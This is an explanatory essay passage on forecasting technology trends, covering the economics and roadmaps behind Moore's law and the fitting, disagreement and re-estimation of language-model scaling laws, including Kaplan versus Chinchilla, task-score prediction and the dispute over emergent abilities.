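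The 57-inch wafer also counts against the idea of a natural trajectory. The trend line behind it had fitted well for about fifteen years, but to stay on it until 2000, wafer diameter would have had to double every six and a half years. Larger wafers require larger silicon crystals with very few flaws, and Moore was impressed that manufacturers had got as far as they did. He said he had made some of his extrapolations just to show how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials.

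Another explanation is that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies expect density to double by a certain date, assume that their rivals will manage it, and spend whatever is needed to keep up. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, held something like this view. *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) cites his remark that the law is really about people's beliefs. This explains the shift to two-year generations very well, but not the early years, because Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, and the trend was already sixteen years old by then. Belief also failed to keep clock speeds rising after 2004, although chip makers had good reason to want faster processors and had been selling them on speed for years.

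Moore's law appears accurate partly because people redefined it. They applied the name to the pace of the 1980s only after observing that pace, so the law can hardly have caused it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The third account treats the trend as a management tool. Managers used it to decide what the next process had to achieve and to have the money and machines ready in time. This resembles the prophecy account but allows for a target to be wrong. The working groups treated the roadmap as a plan, rewriting it completely every other year and updating it in between. This account fits the 1990s best. For the 1960s and early 1970s, competition to lower the cost per component is probably enough to explain the trend.

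Each account gives a forecaster something different to check. If the pace comes from the technology, the main question is how much more improvement physics allows. If it comes from rivalry, the forecaster should check whether firms still lose business when they fall behind and whether enough firms remain to cover for one that fails. If it comes from planning, it matters who draws up the plan and who pays for it. Most of the evidence after 1980 favours the last two accounts, and a trend of that kind lasts only while the coordination and funding continue.

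### What a square millimetre costs

Moore liked to describe chip making as a property business. The price of finished silicon had stayed close to $1 billion an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the industry. In 2006, microprocessors sold for about $2 billion an acre and memory for $0.8 billion. If the price per area is constant, every doubling of density halves the cost of a transistor, so buyers benefit even if silicon itself gets no cheaper.

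The price stayed constant even though factories were becoming much more expensive to equip. Moore showed that the cost of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, had risen exponentially, and he thought the same was true of most other equipment. The machines then in development used extreme ultraviolet light, which nearly every material absorbs, so they had to steer it with mirrors. Moore mentioned a design with more than thirty reflections, each of which kept 60 to 70% of the light. Even at 70%, thirty reflections leave about 1/44,000 of the light.

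Moore also saw that capital costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. Companies couldn't respond by skipping a generation, because those that fell behind had higher costs and slower products. That kind of competition tends to drive companies out. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* names only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as leading chipmakers. If one of them struggles with a generation, far fewer others can keep to the schedule than in the days of the 64-kilobit DRAM.

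Hutcheson, an analyst who had championed Moore's law for over forty years, declared it dead in October 2025 because, in his view, wafer cost per unit area is now rising faster than density. If density rises by 20% and the cost per square millimetre by 25%, for example, each transistor costs about 4% more than before. If the law is defined by cost per transistor, it can end while transistors are still shrinking. That definition is close to what Moore meant in 1965, when he was writing about the cheapest component.

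Analysts disagree about when costs stopped falling. Asterisk used figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor was lowest in 2011, fourteen years before Hutcheson's announcement, and had risen back to roughly its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre generation. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) more cautiously describes the old cost benefits as diminishing. New Electronics' *The big squeeze* likewise reports that chipmakers find it increasingly hard to offer the cost reductions they once did. Outsiders mostly have to estimate what a wafer costs to make, which is one reason to trust the direction of these figures more than the dates.

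### What is still rising

The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, started a successor the same year, and its *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems* lists new editions and updates up to 2025. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) still projects power, performance, area and cost over fifteen years, and it also covers packaging, autonomous machines and the environmental effects of factories. The industry still has a common plan, but the plan no longer centres on doubling a single number.

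Logic density is still improving, but in smaller steps. Logic is the part of a chip that computes rather than stores data. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, calls its newest process in production N2, for "2 nanometres", although no important dimension of it is that small. Lammers, reporting a presentation by TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap, says N2 improves area by 1.15 times over the previous generation, along with 15% more speed or 30% less power. Five steps of that size would double the density. Yeap also said that N2 had met its goals "at the projected cost", but a process can do that without making each transistor cheaper.

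The next full step is A14, which TSMC plans to put into production in 2028 with more than 20% higher logic density than N2. A13, a refinement that TSMC announced in April 2026, shrinks the chip area by another 6%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. These are TSMC's claims about its own products, and A14 and A13 do not exist yet, so the claims are better evidence of what TSMC considers feasible than of what it will deliver.

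Memory density has improved less than logic density. Processors keep data they need quickly in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is made on the same chip as the logic. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding that the SRAM cell in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, was identical to the one in the previous generation, its 5-nanometre process. For the 2-nanometre generation, both TSMC and Intel claim 38 megabits per square millimetre, a gain of just under 20%. A processor with a lot of memory on it therefore gains less from a new process than the figure for logic suggests.

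Imec, a Belgian research organisation that works with most of the large manufacturers, published a roadmap in 2026 that runs to 2038. It uses two dimensions of the standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic: the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and the cell's height. Their product is a common stand-in for the area a logic gate takes up. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

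| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Product (nm²) | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | in production | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 22% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 26% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 23% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 25% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 38% |

The 22% gain for A14 agrees with TSMC's "more than 20%". Under these plans, density would grow about 2.7 times between 2028 and 2038, which means doubling every seven years. In 1975 Moore expected density to double every two years. Density would still grow exponentially, but extending the old trend to 2038 would overestimate growth over those ten years by a factor of about twelve.

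We can split this growth the way Moore split his in 1975. Counted in doublings, about 85% comes from shorter cells and 15% from a finer gate pitch, which doesn't improve between A10 and A5. From A7 onwards, shorter cells depend on stacking one kind of transistor on top of the other, which no manufacturer yet does in volume. The plan relies on what Moore called "cleverness" because ordinary shrinking has nearly stopped. Moore doubted that cleverness could keep increasing density, because he could see the wasted space running out.

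Actual processes can also fall well short of the roadmap. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's 18A, a rival to N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of 160 nanometres in its densest form. Its cells are therefore about 26% larger than imec's figure for that generation. The companies also no longer agree on when to adopt new equipment. Imec and Intel expect to use the next type of lithography machine at the A14 generation, but TSMC does not.

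Heat will also get worse, because stacked transistors give off more heat from the same area, and imec expects packages that use kilowatts of power. Its engineers are therefore planning the cooling and power supply together with the transistors. The demand that is supposed to pay for this comes mainly from AI.

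## Checking the fit of a language-model loss curve

Unlike Moore, who had to plot whatever chips the industry made, developers of language models can make their own data points, because small models are cheap to train. They train a family of models with the same recipe, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text, and record each model's loss. They then fit a formula to the losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger run that they can afford only once. The curve is controlled, because the models differ mainly in scale.

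Controlled curves avoid comparisons between unlike products, such as a logic gate and a shift register, but they can still mislead. The two best-known curves both fitted their data closely, yet the model sizes they implied differed by a factor of about seven at the scale of the largest models of 2021.

### Two curves and two recommendations

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most runs had 250,000 training steps, each of which adjusted the parameters once using about 524,000 tokens. They fitted a separate power law for each resource that might limit a model's performance when the others were plentiful.

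| Scarce resource | Fitted loss | Range covered | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | six orders of magnitude | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | just over two | 20% lower |
| Training compute (C, in FLOP) | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | eight | 11% lower |

The compute law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that this size grows as C^0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this seems at odds with the loss exponents, which show that extra text lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. Kaplan and colleagues argued that larger models learn more from each token.

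"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also notes that its laws cannot all hold forever. If training data grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommends, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimates that this happens at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and describes that point as still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published four months later, used about a third of that amount.

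Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The fitted value was 1.69.
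- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With less rounded values (E = 1.693, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849), the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477, or 2.53. If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the model has 3.16 billion parameters and trains on 63 billion tokens. The formula then gives 1.693 + 0.244 + 0.344, or 2.28, which is 10% lower. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 8%, because E does not shrink. Kaplan's compute law, which has no such constant, lowers it by 11% every time.

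The formula also gives the best model size for a fixed budget. A 1% larger model leaves room for about 1% less text, so the best size is the one at which a slight increase would save as much loss by adding parameters as it would add by reducing data. This size grows with the budget C as C^(β/(α+β)), which is about C^0.46 with these values.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent in two other ways. They got 0.50 by taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. They got 0.49 by training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and finding the size with the lowest loss for each budget. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should use about three times the parameters and three times the text.

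Within the range of the experiments, the two papers differ only modestly. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's first method gives 2.86 billion, a factor of 1.6. The gap widens with compute because Kaplan's exponent is 0.73 and Hoffmann's is 0.50. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, Hoffmann's first method gives 67 billion parameters, while extending Kaplan's law gives about 480 billion.

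### The test at equal compute

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation on a run well above the range of the fit. The largest of their nine fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Gopher used about 190 times as much. They trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens).

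Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of writing. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed not only in scale but also in their optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), their way of splitting text into tokens and their mix of sources. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that, with four times as much training text, Chinchilla was also more likely to have been trained on the test passages. In a cleaner, small-scale test, they trained two models at 10²¹ FLOP with the same proportions and settings, one about the optimal size under Kaplan's law and the other about the optimal size under their own. The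 сmaller model, which followed their own law, ended with the lower loss. This test also compared the two laws directly, which the Gopher test did not, because the optimal size under Kaplan's law was even larger than Gopher.

Together, these tests are good evidence that developers had been making models too large, but much weaker evidence for the exact size to choose. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, but they tested only the upper end of that range. They had only two comparable runs at that budget, and none with a model size between those two.

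The improvement in loss was also small. The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. That is a reduction of about 2%.

### Why two good fits disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for nearly every run, so when they judged a model early, its learning rate had hardly begun to fall. This made short training runs look worse than they would have if the rate had been fully lowered.

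Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for very little. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the recipe in stages, using over 900 training runs on models of up to 901 million parameters. The target was Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens in each step. These are the results on one of the two datasets:

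| Recipe | Exponent for best model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no gradual lowering | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal training run for many small models, so those models had to train on too much text to complete it. The large fixed batch had a similar effect, because it allowed only a few hundred steps at small budgets. All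 three problems mainly distorted the results for small models, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, was above 0.99 at every stage. A forecaster who saw only the first row would have had an almost perfect fit to a relation that came partly from the length of the warm-up. The 95% interval in that row, 0.82 to 0.85, would not have revealed this either, because it measured how much the answer would vary if someone repeated the experiment with the same mistakes.

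Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embeddings, the parameters that represent each word or word-piece as a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial losses for models of the sizes that Kaplan had trained, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, although Hoffmann's formula implied about 0.5. With embeddings left out, the true relation was a curve, and the fitted power law matched its slope over the range of small models.

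They also trained five tiny models (0.8 to 4.6 million parameters) and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings because models of different depths then fell on a single line, but this also made their extrapolation worse.

Porian et al. and Pearce and Song agree that Kaplan's way of counting mattered and that the learning-rate schedule did not matter much. They explain the rest of the discrepancy differently, partly because one analysis starts from the raw exponent of 0.88 and the other from the corrected 0.73. Both are consistent with Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.5.

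### An error in the better curve

Hoffmann's formula also had a problem, which was not found for two years. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit but did not have the losses. They read the position of each dot in one of the Hoffmann paper's charts from the image file and estimated each loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They dropped five with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

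| Constant | Original | Re-estimated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data noticeably worse, partly because of rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, while comments in its source file had 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. The rest of the discrepancy came from the fitting program. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit.

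The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the formula to random samples of their data, but each time the program stopped close to where it had started, so the answers were nearly identical. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

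A careful reader could have suspected a problem in 2022, because the other two methods in the same paper gave intervals of 0.488 to 0.502 and 0.462 to 0.534, and neither contains 0.455. Three estimates of one quantity from largely the same runs should not disagree this much. The original formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The re-estimated formula implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's actual training.

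The error had much less effect on the predicted loss. Both sets of constants give a loss of 2.53 for the model with 1 billion parameters in the example above. At ten times the compute they give 2.28 and 2.29, and at Chinchilla's scale, nearly 5,000 times the compute, they give 1.92 and 1.97. The constants can differ so much because they offset each other within the range of the data, where a larger B with a larger β gives nearly the same data term.

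The best model size is harder to estimate than the loss because the loss hardly changes near that size. With the re-estimated constants, training a model with 40 billion parameters instead of 70 billion at Gopher's compute budget raises the loss by only about 0.003. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A fit can therefore predict the loss well but the best size for the next model poorly, so forecasters should be clear about which of the two they need it for.

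### Range and choice of formula

The range of the data matters less than how far the forecast goes beyond the largest runs and whether the runs nearest to the forecast follow the same slope as the rest. A wide range usually makes a fit more trustworthy, but Kaplan's data, which covered eight orders of magnitude of compute, led to worse recommendations than Hoffmann's fixed budgets, which covered fewer than three. Kaplan's range was wide because it began with extremely small models, whose results made the line curve.

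Anyone with the data can check the slope by refitting without the smallest models. Hoffmann and colleagues split the best runs into thirds by compute, fitted each third separately and got different slopes. They thought this meant the best models for very large amounts of compute might be smaller than they had predicted, but they still used a single straight line for the main result.

Refitting the curve cannot detect a change that begins beyond the largest run. Only a larger run can, and only if the forecaster records the prediction before seeing the result, as OpenAI later did for GPT-4. Chinchilla was a good test of this kind, though it was only one run.

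The forecast also depends on which formula is fitted to the data. Suppose the re-estimated version of Hoffmann's formula is exactly right, and a forecaster who knows only the losses at 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP draws a straight line through them on logarithmic axes. Halfway between the two points, the line is wrong by about 0.01. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing a model's random starting values shifts its loss by about 0.02, so the forecaster could not tell the line from the curve in that range. Two orders of magnitude beyond the second point, the line predicts a loss of 1.88 when the true value is 2.03. One order of magnitude beyond that, it predicts 1.70, which is below 1.82, the formula's lower limit for any model.

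Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law. That agreement may reflect habit as much as evidence. They also found that most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce the fit, and they proposed a checklist for future ones. The choice of equation, the training setup (as with Kaplan's warm-up) and the fitting method (as with Hoffmann's early stop) can each change the conclusion. Porian and colleagues published their code, data and trained models, so others should be able to check their results without reconstructing them from the colours of dots in a plot.

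In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) use a formula that can bend, made of several straight segments on logarithmic axes joined by smooth breaks. They add terms for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text, and for badly chosen settings such as too high a learning rate. They fit the formula to some of the runs, test it on held-out runs, and report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with Hoffmann's type of formula.

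Scoring a formula on held-back runs is a better test than closeness of fit, because a more flexible formula nearly always fits the old data better. But a more flexible formula also needs more data, because it has more constants to estimate. Hoffmann's formula has five constants. The core of the flexible formula has seven with two inputs and a single break, and each further break adds four. Estimating where a break is also requires some runs from beyond it.

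In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to continue the curves of other models. They predicted accuracy on tasks, not loss, but their results are a useful warning about fits in general. The fixed formulas they tried, including one with breaks, had about four times as much error on new families of models as on repeat runs of familiar models. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained the result 77.6% of the time, a kind of check that Hoffmann's original intervals would have failed.

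Even a good fit applies only to the training recipe behind it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that at Gopher's budget, Hoffmann's parametric formula gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's fixed-budget method gives 73 billion on C4, a different collection of web text. The early stop probably explains much of that gap, but different data can also change the answer. The effect of changing the recipe is clearer for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of predicting one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to them and found exponents similar to those for next-token models, but the best amount of training text for a given budget was 2.2 to 6.7 times as large. A forecaster applying a published curve to a new kind of model can therefore rely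 more on its slope than on its level.

### Whether theory explains the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues had nothing like Dennard's rule to explain their exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues could justify the three terms of their formula, but they measured exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, while the theory they cited suggested about 0.5 for both.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of the text. The argument goes like this:

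1. Tokens far apart in a text are less closely related than neighbouring ones. Suppose the strength of the relation falls with their distance n as n^(−r).
2. A model can learn a relation only if it stands out from chance. With P tokens of training text, chance produces apparent relations of a strength proportional to 1/√P.
3. Setting the two equal gives the greatest distance at which the model can learn anything useful, which grows as P^(1/(2r)). If r is 1, for example, a hundred times the text lets the model use ten times as much context.
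4. More context makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose the avoidable uncertainty falls with the length of the context as n^(−g).
5. Together these make the avoidable part of the loss fall as P^(−g/(2r)).

They measured g as 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the losses of models they trained on each dataset without adjusting any constant, which is rare in the field. However, the test still depended partly on neural networks, because counting every possible context directly is infeasible and they estimated g from the losses of trained models instead.

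The derivation applies only when data is scarce but model size and compute are plentiful. It gives no exponent for parameters or compute, so it gives no reason to prefer Hoffmann's way of dividing a compute budget to Kaplan's. It also assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything within the context it can use, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks.

The theory gives forecasters a reason to expect a different slope when developers change the training text, since the old and new text have different statistics. But most forecasts of language models use a curve of loss against compute, and nobody has yet derived the exponent of that curve for a modern model. Larger training runs remain the main evidence that the curve will continue.

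## Checking whether lower loss predicts success at a task

A loss curve forecasts how well a model will predict text. Forecasting whether the model will pass an exam or write working code also requires knowing how success at that task depends on loss, and that relation is much less regular.

Gwern Branwen has complained that loss is the easiest quantity to extrapolate but rarely the one of interest. He suspects that the overall loss curve is smooth only because it averages over hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which improves in bursts. But researchers can measure how task scores depend on loss, and many have tried.

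### Ten correct tokens in a row

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% of the time when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9, and 90% when p is 0.99. With partial credit, the same three models would average 5, 9 and 9.9 tokens right out of ten, which looks like steady progress.

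The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, so the share of fully correct answers is e^(−10 × loss). Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on these tokens. (Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly, but a steep curve keeps the table short.)

| Compute | Loss per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
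| 1× | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100× | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

The loss follows an exact power law, but a tester with 200 questions would probably see no correct answers from the smallest model and about four from the next one. Someone with only those two results might reasonably conclude that language models can't do the task.

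The point at which success at the task starts to rise also depends on the length of the answer. A model that gets 99% of tokens right gets every token right in 90% of ten-token answers but only 37% of hundred-token answers.

Real errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a digit in an addition will probably get the next digit wrong too. When errors cluster, more answers are completely correct than p¹⁰ implies. In the extreme case, a model that gets 90% of its tokens right makes all its errors in a tenth of its answers, so 90% of its answers are entirely correct, rather than the 35% expected if errors were independent. Average loss therefore doesn't determine the exact score, even when it is measured only on the answer tokens. A published loss curve is a less direct measure still, because it averages over all kinds of text, and the answers to any particular task are a tiny part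 of that text.

### Tasks that get worse with scale

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. One possible reason, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, is that the wrong answer is sometimes more probable as text than the right one. In those cases, a larger model gives the wrong answer more consistently because it estimates the probability of text more accurately.

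One such task, Hindsight Neglect, is to decide whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt starts with correctly labelled examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The test question breaks that pattern. For example, a player might have a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $5, and then lose. The bet was worth taking because its expected gain was $8.50, but a model that has learned from the examples to go by the outcome will answer that it was not.

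Inverse scaling is consistent with the loss curve. The questions that show it are so rare in ordinary text that a model can get worse at them while its overall loss keeps falling.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers a model that is several generations old, but its forecasts are still worth reading because OpenAI made them before it knew the results. The report includes one loss forecast, one task forecast and one trend that reversed.

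The loss forecast extrapolated the furthest in compute. OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant, L = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Chinchilla forecast had extrapolated by a factor of only about 190. OpenAI measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

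The task forecast was about HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes early progress visible. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 45%, and it barely changes if the second rate rises tenfold to 1%. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 3%, and the same improvement raises that to 9.5%.

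The drawback is that zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every fitted model had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' performance. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where a curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted GPT-4's result very accurately. OpenAI wrote that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

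This is good evidence that a task score can be predictable over three orders of magnitude of compute. But the forecast covers only problems that smaller models could solve occasionally. It does not show whether GPT-4 would solve a problem that no smaller model could, which is often the more interesting question. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, even when the average for a group improves smoothly. Outsiders cannot repeat the fit, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or compute, and the charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

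OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. Accuracy on it had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecaster who extended the downward trend would have got the direction wrong. The smaller models on OpenAI's chart include some that it offered to customers, so they may have differed from GPT-4 in more than scale, which could account for some of the reversal.

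### The dispute over emergent abilities

A year before the GPT-4 report, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. These are some of their examples:

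| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, which tests for truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

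The last task is the one on which GPT-3 scored 49.4%. Scores had stayed flat as models grew up to GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM kept the usual one-directional design and did better than guessing once it was large enough, so the flat curve had not shown a limit of that design.

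The scale at which an ability appears depends on more than the task, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. Better training data or a different prompt can lower it. After Google fine-tuned its LaMDA model to write out its working, doing so began to help with 8-digit additions at 40 million parameters. That took about 1/3,500 of the compute at which GPT-3 began to manage 4- and 5-digit sums without written working.

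Small models can also give misleading results about methods. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting) beat ordinary prompting on maths problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped those with around 100 billion, although another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A developer who tried either method only on small models would probably have given up on it.

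In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer put the claim strongly in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." For the same outputs, an all-or-nothing measure can show a sudden jump where a measure with partial credit shows gradual improvement, as in the ten-token example. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and his colleagues scored additions by how close the digits were to the right answer, larger models did steadily better.

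Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still flat, but this improvement did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also argued that partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because they had found them on classification tasks too, where the model only picks a label and cannot get a long answer partly right.

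Later evidence partly supports that objection. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit, including questions about the chemical elements, translation between French and English, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both measures, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve only once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

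Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would help a forecaster who knew the threshold loss, since the loss curve would give the compute needed to reach it, but the threshold is unknown until someone trains a model past it.

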